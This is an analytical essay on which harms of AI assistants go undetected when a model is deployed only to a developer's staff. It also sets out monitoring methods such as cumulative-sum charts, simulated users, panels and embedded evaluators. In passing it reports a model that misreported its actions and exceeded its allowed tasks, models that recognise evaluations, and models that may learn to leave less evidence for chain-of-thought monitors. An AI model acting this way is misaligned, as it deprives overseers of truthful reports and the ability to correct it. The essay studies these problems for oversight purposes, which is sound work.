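A longer record would still leave the cause uncertain, as the work by OpenAI and MIT shows. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. But in the trial, which assigned voice or text at random, the text conversations contained more emotion, so the usage figures alone don't establish that talking aloud makes people more emotional. The results may differ partly because one study counted by conversation and the other by message. In ordinary use, people also choose text for different purposes, such as work, and the trial removed that choice.

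The same problem would arise with the woman's late nights. She might be staying up because of the assistant, or talking to it because she can't sleep. To learn which, researchers would have to ask about her sleep and her friends over several months, and compare her with similar people who don't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a similar design on a smaller scale. Researchers gave some participants a companion chatbot and others word games for 21 days, surveyed both groups about loneliness and their social lives, and invited them back four weeks after the 21 days ended.

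## Which of these harms would an internal-only deployment never register?

In an internal-only deployment, only the developer's own staff and systems use the working model. The developer can therefore study the model's long-term effects only on its staff, unless it recruits other people. Staff are well placed to notice some harms, but others will hardly ever arise among them.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy a growing number of their most capable AI systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. They focus on two dangers, an AI system that schemes its way out of human control and a company that gains great power unnoticed, and set most other risks aside.

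### Who uses the models, and for what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and that 73% of them were unrelated to paid work. Work messages had more than tripled in a year, while other messages had grown eightfold. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. Another 1.9%, or about 50 million a day, were about relationships and personal reflection.

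Nearly half of the messages from adults came from people under 26. The researchers left out users who gave their age as under 18, so the study has no data on children. They also excluded company and university accounts. OpenAI publishes regularly updated figures on the same consumer plans in *Signals individual data*, where it warns that such data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

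The move away from work happened mostly because existing users changed their habits, not because a different kind of person joined. So a company could study its early users closely and still be wrong about how the same people would use the product a year later. The work-related share kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and people over 35 were sending a growing share of the messages in nearly every country.

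Developers' accounts of how their own staff use AI are almost entirely about work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated approximately 90% of the company's internal code. It also cites OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers about their jobs, and OpenAI's first published monitor covered coding agents. None of this shows how often staff talk to a model about a divorce or a sleepless night. Some probably do, but employees who know that their employer's monitor reads every session have a good reason to discuss such things elsewhere.

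Staff may also use a different version of the system than the public does. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These versions may flatter people more or less than the public one does.

The risk varies greatly with the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% each for health and society, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations in the sample. A workforce that talks to the model mainly about software would therefore meet these patterns much less often, even if the model behaved the same way with everyone.

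The subject of a conversation is an imperfect sign of dependence, though. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, heavy users who kept to non-personal subjects showed more dependence, so an engineer could come to rely on a model for every small decision without mentioning her feelings.

### A verdict on each harm

The table covers the case where only a company's staff use its model. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence about each harm and on how staff use differs from public use.

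| Harm | Does the behaviour occur internally? | Does the injury? | Who could notice? | How soon? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross loss of quality | Yes | Yes | Almost any engineer | Hours or days | Probably noticed |
| Slight loss of quality | Yes | Yes | Someone who compares thousands of scored tasks | Weeks, if anyone compares them | Present but easily missed |
| Misleading results | Yes | Yes | Someone who repeats the analysis | Days to years | Present but easily missed |
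| Sycophancy towards researchers | Yes | Yes | A colleague with no stake in the idea | Often only when the idea fails | Present but easily missed |
| Weakening research taste | Yes | Yes | Outside experts, or a group that tests itself | Months or years | Present but easily missed |
| Flattery about private quarrels | Occasionally | Occasionally | The other person in the quarrel | Days, but they have no reason to tell the company | Never registered |
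| Dependence among vulnerable users | Rarely | Rarely | Family, friends, doctors | Months | Never registered |
| Effects across a population | Only on a small scale | Too small to measure | Researchers who compare very large groups | Years | Never registered |

Staff would probably notice a large drop in quality, such as an agent suddenly failing half its tasks, because they use the agent all day, remember what it could do last week and know whom to ask. Anthropic's staff missed the reasoning bug in Claude Code partly because they were using a different version from customers, which can't happen in a deployment that has no customers.

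A slight loss is harder to detect inside a company than outside it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems need no fixed versions or release dates, so engineers can keep adjusting them and split them into variants. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by 0.2 points a week, from 70% to 67% over fifteen weeks. By the formula used for the customer-service agent, detecting the fall from one week to the next would take about 825,000 scored tasks from each week. Comparing the first version with the last would take only about 3,755 from each, but the company can do that only if it kept the first version or comparable records of its work.

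Misleading results, sycophancy and weakening taste all cause harm inside the company, and may cause more there than anywhere else because AI developers delegate so much research to agents. The company may have no one whose opinion is independent of the model. If five researchers each ask the company's agent about a new idea and it encourages all five, they will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently when they meet, although they all got it from the same agent.

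Work that leaves the company gets outside readers. The wrong sign in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts was found within a day of publication, possibly thanks to outside experts. A result that stays inside the company may never get a reader who is looking for mistakes.

A company has a chance of registering these harms, even if it often won't. Its staff can rerun an analysis on the original data, and have reason to, because they lose months of work if they believe a false result. Some also use competitors' models, and may notice that those models disagree with them more often than the company's own do.

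Dependence is different because most of the people at risk don't work for the developer. Suppose the woman who moved to a new city and stayed up talking to an assistant did work there. Her manager might notice that she was tired and no longer came to lunch, but would have no reason to connect this with conversations at home. If she told someone, the company would know about one case but not how common the problem was. People in an acute crisis are also less likely to be at work, and the company employs hardly anyone under 18.

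Effects across a population can be too small to detect in a workforce of any normal size. Suppose an assistant reduced everyone's well-being by 0.024 standard deviations, the difference that the year-long study of Character.AI users linked to lost contact with other people. Even if a company with 5,000 staff randomly chose half to go without the assistant, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.024 would take about 27,000 people in each group.

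The same effect would matter in a very large population. If well-being follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.024 standard deviations among 1.2 billion users would push about 1.6 million more of them to over two standard deviations below the old average.

### No cases among 5,000 staff

Suppose all 5,000 staff use the model for a year and the company finds no case of severe dependence. Statistically, this would suggest that such cases are rare, but it would not establish that they are extremely rare.

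If each person independently has a probability p of becoming a case, the chance of finding none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 5,000 people the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which would be 720,000 people among 1.2 billion users. (The 5,000 and the 1.2 billion are illustrative, but 1.2 billion is plausible for a product such as ChatGPT.) The real number could be much lower, or zero, but the company can't rule out anything up to 720,000.

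A random sample of 5,000 weekly ChatGPT users would almost certainly include some who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show such signs. At that rate, the expected number in the sample would be 7.5, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 1,800.

But a company doesn't choose its staff at random from the public. Suppose that 2% of the public are especially vulnerable, because of isolation or illness, for example, and that 5% of those people become severely dependent, while nobody else does. The overall rate is 0.1%, or 1.2 million people. If hiring happens to exclude the vulnerable group, there will be no cases among the staff. A company with 50,000 such employees would also find none, and would calculate an upper bound of only 72,000 people. That bound would seem ten times more precise, but it would be further from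 the actual figure of 1.2 million.

The calculation also assumes that the company finds every case. If it would learn of only one case in ten, because people hide their dependence or don't recognise it, the bound rises to 0.6%, or 7.2 million people. Most of the 5,000 may also never have used the model in a way that could make them dependent. If only 200 of them ever discussed their personal lives with it, the sample for that kind of use is 200 people, and the bound is about 1.5%.

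Two months of use also can't show what a model does to people's friendships over a year. The figure of 720,000 is therefore generous to the company, because it is based on the assumptions that staff are typical users and that all their problems would have come to light within the period.

### The signals that come from outside

A public release generates information whether or not the company wants it. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use generates none of these, so regulators learn only what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper argue this from how oversight works, without measuring how much each signal contributes.

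They are mainly concerned with what governments and the public can see, but a developer that deploys a model only internally loses the same information about it. User reports led Anthropic to the causes of both declines in Claude's quality, and public use exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days of its release. The researchers who gave chatbots both sides of a family quarrel were able to run that test because anyone can use the apps. All these signals have gaps, since people seldom complain about flattery they enjoy.

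Some information about internal use does leave the company. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. But a company could comply fully without mentioning that its researchers had become worse at choosing experiments, since that isn't a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper point out that such reporting depends on insiders recognising that something is wrong, which an employee wouldn't do if she took a model's flattery for a fair opinion.

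### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex the following month. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* doesn't name.

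This is good evidence that a company can register some misleading outputs without public users. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and the company gave up a major release because of it. But a false report of an agent's actions is one of the easier kinds of misleading output to catch, because testers can compare the report with the record of tool calls. If the report includes a test run and the record contains no such command, testers can see the discrepancy without expert judgement. An analysis that reports every step truthfully but reaches the wrong conclusion is much harder to catch.

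The model was also better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Staff would probably have liked this, and engineers who judged the model by how much work it finished might have preferred it to the earlier version. This resembles the GPT-4o update, where users' favourable reactions outweighed testers' doubts, except that this time the test results decided the outcome.

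Withholding the model protected the public from its known faults, but it also kept outside users from discovering others. They couldn't find out, for example, whether it was slightly more flattering than its predecessor or more likely to make people dependent. The model became an internal-only deployment if OpenAI's staff kept using it for ordinary work after September, but the press reports don't say whether they did.

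OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as intended for complex professional work and better at following users' directions in documents and spreadsheets. The two announcements were nearly two months apart, so the public soon had a related model to test, though not the same one.

### If nobody outside uses it, who gets hurt?

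One objection is that a model with no outside users can't harm outsiders, for example by keeping a lonely teenager up at night or taking a stranger's side in a quarrel. If a company would never detect dependence among vulnerable users because it has no such users, that gap seems harmless.

The objection is correct about direct harm. A company that withholds a model prevents all the injuries the model would have caused in public, including those the company knows nothing about. Withholding the model may be the safest decision available.

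Kwon and Casper reply that internal deployment is "upstream" of public products, because companies use their internal systems to build the models they later release. Suppose a team asks its internal agent how to test the next public model for emotional dependence. The agent recommends scoring 10,000 single conversations with a classifier and advises against a slower, more expensive three-month study of real users. The team agrees, the model passes the weaker test, and over the following year some of its users become dependent on it, though they have never used the internal agent.

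The company might also release the internal model later, or reuse part of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before developers train it further to behave as they want. A tendency that originates in the base model could reappear in every product built on it, but the company can leave behind a tendency that comes from the later training.

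The reports on GPT-6.1 don't show which of these happened. OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to train the model with rewards for correct behaviour. Bloomberg doesn't say whether GPT-6.2 shares the earlier model's base, or how it performed on the two evaluations. So the case shows that a tendency could pass from a withheld model to a public one, but not that any did.

Sharma and colleagues found a less direct route, through the reward models that developers use in training. They gave invented prompts to a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. A model trained on its scores could acquire the same tendency, even if it had a different base. But the experiment measured only the reward model's preferences, not their effect on a finished product, and developers also use other training methods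 that might counteract them.

Similar failings can appear in different models without passing from one to another. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their research experiment with a model from a different company, nearly all the failures recurred. Both companies' training methods may produce the same weaknesses, in which case a developer's next model may have them too. However, two models on one project are only weak evidence for this.

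The evidence that these particular tendencies carry over is weak. The routes are plausible, and companies do reuse base models and train new models on reward models' scores, but none of this work measures how often flattery or poor research judgement survives from one model to the next. Later training can reduce a bad tendency, as OpenAI's update to GPT-5 apparently did with undesirable replies about emotional reliance. But the company already knew about that problem from public use, and a company is much less likely to train away a tendency it has never noticed.

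Defenders of internal deployment can reasonably point out that most large developers still have older models in public use, which supply complaints, ratings and millions of conversations every day. A company can therefore learn about some of these harms, such as people becoming attached to chatbots, without releasing its newest model. OpenAI, for example, could use the descriptions of emotional reliance it developed for ChatGPT to test how a staff-only model responds to simulated users who show the same signs.

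Feedback on older models should work well for harms that those models already cause in a recognisable form, but less well if a new model changes how people behave. Disempowerment potential in Sharma and colleagues' ratings data rose at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though the cause is unknown. If the new models contributed to the rise, feedback on the older ones would have given too favourable a picture of their effects.

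Feedback on earlier models also goes out of date. A two-month gap between an internal model and related public models is probably tolerable for most of these harms, but Stix and colleagues think companies may gradually cut back their public releases to stay ahead of competitors. After two years of that, a developer would be judging its newest system by complaints about a much older one, while its researchers relied on the new system to decide which of those complaints still mattered.

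## What can detect these harms instead?

A company can find evidence of a slow decline in quality in the results of thousands of tasks, and evidence of dependence on a chatbot in changes to a person's sleep and friendships. Each method suits only some of the harms, and many cost more than a monitor that reads transcripts.

### A chart that adds up small shortfalls

A company that scores some of its agent's work every week can use a cumulative-sum chart to detect a slow decline. E. S. Page of Cambridge published the method in 1954 for industrial quality control. The chart keeps a running total of how far results fall short of normal:

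S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (baseline − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the success rate in week t, and S_t is the total after that week, starting from zero. The company subtracts an allowance, k, every week so that small dips don't build up. Because the total can't go below zero, a run of good weeks can't offset a later fall. The company investigates when S_t reaches a limit, h.

Suppose the customer-service agent's success rate falls from its baseline of 70% to 67%, with k = 1.5 and h = 6 points. Each week adds 70 − 67 − 1.5 = 1.5 points to the total, which reaches 6 and triggers the alarm in the fourth week. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the fall that the company wants to detect.

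Real results also vary by chance. Documentation from SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes how to choose k and h by the average time to an alarm, which should be long if nothing has changed and short after a real fall. A standard approximation gives roughly these times for the agent, with k at 1.5:

| Tasks scored per week | Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a fall to 67% |
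|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 11 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 230 | 6 | 38 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 500 | 6 | 7 years | 5 weeks |
| 230 | 15 | 17 years | 10 weeks |

With 500 tasks a week, the company would detect the fall after about 2,300 tasks, fewer than the 3,755 per version in the earlier calculation. But the chart assumes the company knows the baseline exactly. If the true baseline is 69% instead of 70%, a false alarm comes after about 37 weeks on average instead of seven years.

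The chart can also detect a gradual decline. If the success rate falls by 0.2 points a week and there is no noise, the alarm comes in week 15. The baseline has to stay fixed, though, because if the company keeps recalculating it from recent weeks, it falls along with the success rate.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that companies should monitor deployed models this way. They could track error rates, refusals or users' corrections, and respond to an alarm by running an audit or suspending a feature. Ratings from Anthropic's disempowerment classifiers could be another series to track, but the company would have to keep the classifiers unchanged, or an update to them might set off an alarm.

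Xie's case is theoretical, but an experiment shows that the method can fail if a company tracks the wrong measure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether automatic measures of quality could warn that a model was losing accuracy during a long conversation. GPT-4o-mini lost most of its accuracy early on, but a measure of its consistency fell slowly and much later, and rose between turns 6 and 15. None of the detectors passed any of the study's three evaluations. A chart of how polished an agent's reports are could therefore stay flat while the reports become less accurate.

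### The same tasks every day

A company can give the live system the same tasks every day so that the results on a chart are comparable. *PRISM* (2026) describes a tool that does this for business chatbots. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tool drafts a corrected set of instructions for a person to review.

Daily tests can produce many false alarms. If a chatbot has 200 tests and each has a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one will fail on 87% of days. A company can avoid most of these alarms by rerunning each failed test several times. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. It suggests that the provider had changed something without announcing it, though a single failure could also be chance. The same small study also found problems that an overall score can hide,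 such as a model writing JavaScript instead of Python.

Inexpensive checks can detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a very short prompt every hour and checks whether the model's next-token probabilities have shifted. The researchers used it on 189 publicly available model services for more than four months. At GPT-4.1 prices, it costs $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for a method that repeats benchmark questions, and it detected changes at least as well in a test on altered models.

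The company can use a shift in probabilities to decide when to run more expensive tests, but the shift doesn't show whether the model has become worse. This check also misses faults in the software around the model, such as the bug that deleted Claude Code's old reasoning.

Staff can help find such faults by using the public version, and Anthropic has promised that more of them will. Anthropic also plans to gradually roll out changes that might make its models less capable, which lets a company compare people who have the change with people who don't in the same week. The three faults of spring 2026 affected different groups at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

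### Asking experts later

A fixed set of tasks can't show whether a research group is choosing good questions. To check this, the group could ask outside experts to grade a random sample of its finished projects, much as Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers to grade agents' papers. Unlike those graders, the experts shouldn't know whether a person or an agent made the main decisions.

The experts also need to judge decisions separately from their results. Someone who knows an experiment failed may think running it was foolish, even if it was a sensible risk. The group could therefore record what it knew when it made each important decision, which options it rejected and what it expected to happen. The experts would first grade the decision using only this record. A year later, the group would add what happened.

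Such a record still wouldn't show how the rejected ideas would have turned out. The group could pick a few at random and give each a small trial. If several did better than the ideas it chose, the group would have a reason to doubt its own judgement, or the agent's.

Expert grading takes a lot of expert time. If 20% of projects have a serious flaw, experts would need to grade about 60 projects to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. At two days per project, that is 120 days of work. No AI developer seems to have published results from delayed, blind grading of its own research, so there is little evidence on how well it works.

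Agents can also write papers faster than experts can read them. The research system that Pal and Mueller studied produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. Their software groups recurring criticisms from automated reviews and helps people choose which papers to examine. Pal and Mueller suggest concentrating on borderline papers, but warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors in the papers under review. Experts should therefore also read a random selection of the papers that the software rates highly.

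Even in a serious investigation, people can run out of time to do the analysis themselves. Outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'.

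### Conversations with artificial users

A developer can test an assistant by having another language model play a user and talk to it for hundreds of turns. This works well for detecting sycophancy and behaviour that might encourage dependence, because the developer controls the facts and the length of the conversation. For example, the simulated user could return every evening for ten simulated weeks and mention that she has turned down an invitation from colleagues. The developer can then check whether the assistant encourages her to go next time.

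Long conversations can reveal failures that single questions miss. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even when the tasks didn't get harder. Simulation is also fairly cheap. *PRISM* runs on a developer's own computer, and the only expense is calls to a language model, which writes the tests, simulates the user and judges the replies. But if one model does all three, its blind spots can affect the whole test.

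There is much less evidence that artificial users predict what real people will do. A developer could check this by having artificial users talk to the five chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested on people. If the artificial users responded most strongly to the warmest version, unlike the people in that trial, the developer would have good reason not to rely on them for this question.

The assistant may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models did this in some scenarios, and that the company thinks they may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Developers could make simulations more realistic by basing them on real conversations, used with consent. But simulations can test only the assistant's behaviour, not harms such as losing touch with friends,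 because the user is artificial.

### Following people over time

To find out what happens to people, a company or an independent researcher has to ask them. They could use a panel, a group of people who agree to answer the same questions repeatedly, such as how they sleep, how often they see friends and how they manage without the assistant. If panel members give permission, researchers could compare their answers with their conversations with the assistant. The panel should include people who have stopped using the assistant, because some may have stopped after it harmed them.

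A randomised trial can establish whether the assistant caused a change, which a panel alone can't. By the usual formula, detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 people in each group. If only 37% stay for a year, as in the survey of Character.AI users, each group has to start with about 4,200. Researchers also can't ethically give vulnerable people a chatbot they expect to be harmful, but they could randomly assign some existing users a version that might reduce dependence, such as one that encourages breaks.

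To study skills at work, researchers can randomize which tasks people may do with AI, instead of which people may use it. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how METR did this in its 2025 trial. Each of the 16 developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With early-2025 tools, they took 19% longer on those tasks but believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The method lets a company compare each person's work with and without AI, and no one has to give up their tools for months.

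That design doesn't show whether skills fade over time. To test that, a research group could schedule regular weeks without AI and give people similar problems each time. The group would lose some output in those weeks, and results from the first few days might reflect unfamiliarity with working without AI rather than lost skill. An abrupt break could harm someone who relies on a chatbot emotionally, so researchers would need to get consent and provide some support.

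Drug regulators hear from people outside studies by collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, who don't have to prove that a drug was responsible. A similar system for AI could also accept reports from relatives. The man's brother could report the quarrel that never appeared in the assistant's record, and a doctor could report that a patient had stopped seeing friends.

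Drug regulators look for problems that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose they applied the same method to AI assistants and found that 60 of 2,000 reports about one assistant mentioned withdrawal from friends, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other assistants. The problem's share of reports would be three times as high for the first assistant, at 3% versus 1%. This would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. News coverage can also suddenly increase reports without any increase in harm. Nobody seems to have tested how well such a system works for chatbots.

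Privacy limits all of these methods. To see that someone's conversations are getting longer and later, a company has to link them, and the linked record may reveal a lot about that person's health. The company can reduce the risk by storing only a few labels per conversation, deleting them after a fixed period and reporting figures only for large groups. But these precautions make it harder to follow one person for a year or to discover a harm that nobody thought to label. A company can study a panel of consenting users more closely, although people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

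### When an impression can stop a release

People sometimes notice that something is wrong before anyone can measure it, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o and users did with Claude Code. These impressions are most useful for detecting sycophancy and declines in quality, and they are easy to collect.

It is hard to decide which impressions to act on. Anthropic found the early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from the normal variation in users' feedback. It could plot complaints on cumulative-sum charts, separated by product and group of users, so that a fault affecting a few people isn't hidden by the average. An opt-in test group can describe problems in more detail, but its members may be unusually enthusiastic and may enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

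After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a release if they suggest problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B tests look good. Giving impressions this authority also produces some false alarms.

Suppose 5 of every 100 planned releases have a serious hidden fault. A tester objects to 60% of the faulty releases and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 3 correct objections and 9.5 mistaken ones, so 24% of the objections are right. If a company has three such testers and delays a release only when at least two object, it catches 65% of the faulty releases, and 55% of the delays are justified. This assumes the testers judge independently, so they should write down their opinions before discussing them.

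These figures are invented, but they suggest that an objection should trigger a short delay and a specific test. Delaying a sound model by a week usually does much less harm than releasing a harmful one to hundreds of millions of people. The company should also record which objections proved right, or it won't know whose impressions deserve more weight.

People's impressions of their own performance deserve less trust, as METR's trial showed. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A developer estimating the time saved has to imagine how the work would have gone without AI, whereas a tester comparing two replies can see both.

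### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's programme had begun by 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. The assessments differ considerably:

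| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Similar to an employee's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow, with approval needed to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
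| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Selected models and results for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems |

Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as an evaluator, but in October that partnership was still at an early stage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

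METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. METR could therefore ask staff whether they still trust their own judgement of research, but it couldn't follow customers' conversations to look for dependence.

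OpenAI's programme gives assessors far less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

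Those limits matter for harms that staff notice only vaguely. An engineer might complain to colleagues that an agent's ideas have become dull but not file a report. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

None of the announced assessments focuses on slow declines in quality, weakening research taste or emotional dependence. Transluce's may come closest, because an evaluator checking the coverage of OpenAI's tests could notice that a test for subtle sycophancy is missing or weak. METR will also look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, but only in one training run. Accounts from November describe what OpenAI's assessors plan to do, so there is no evidence yet of what they can find.

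Earlier work by METR at Anthropic shows how much the public may have to take on trust. METR spent more than two months examining how quickly the company was improving its models. According to Infobae, Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

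### Why a measure wears out

Any of these measures can lose its value if a developer trains models to score well on it. A measure of sycophancy, for example, detects some real flattery but also makes mistakes. Training on it rewards a model for a better score, whether the model flatters people less or exploits those mistakes.

Suppose 20 of every 100 replies are sycophantic. A classifier detects the 14 that contain open praise but misses the 6 that uncritically accept the user's version of a quarrel. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged. Afterwards, 2 replies contain open praise, but 16 uncritically accept the user's version. The measured rate has fallen from 14% to 2%, but the true rate only from 20% to 18%.

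Even choosing between finished models by their scores can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a developer tests many versions whose true quality and measurement errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, only half of the top scorer's lead over the average version is real, because measurement error usually raised its score. Training can make this worse by creating new versions that exploit the measure's weaknesses.

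The risk is smaller if the measure closely matches the goal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's full set of tests, correctness improved. A Lean proof can also be a good training target if the formal statement is the right one. Users' thumbs-up ratings are much riskier, as the GPT-4o update showed.

A developer should not train on measures that it can't easily replace, such as blind expert grades, results from user panels and trials, harm reports, and a secret set of tasks and simulated conversations. If it needs a sycophancy classifier for training, it should check the trained model with a different classifier. It should do the same with trajectory monitors, since a model trained to avoid flags might learn to leave less evidence in its chain of thought.

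This has a drawback, because complaints and expert grades contain information that could improve a model. A developer can still use them to find and fix a specific fault, as Anthropic did with users' reports about Claude Code. But if it keeps adjusting a model until the results of the secret tests look good, it is gradually training against those tests too. It should limit how often its engineers see the results and replace the tasks regularly.
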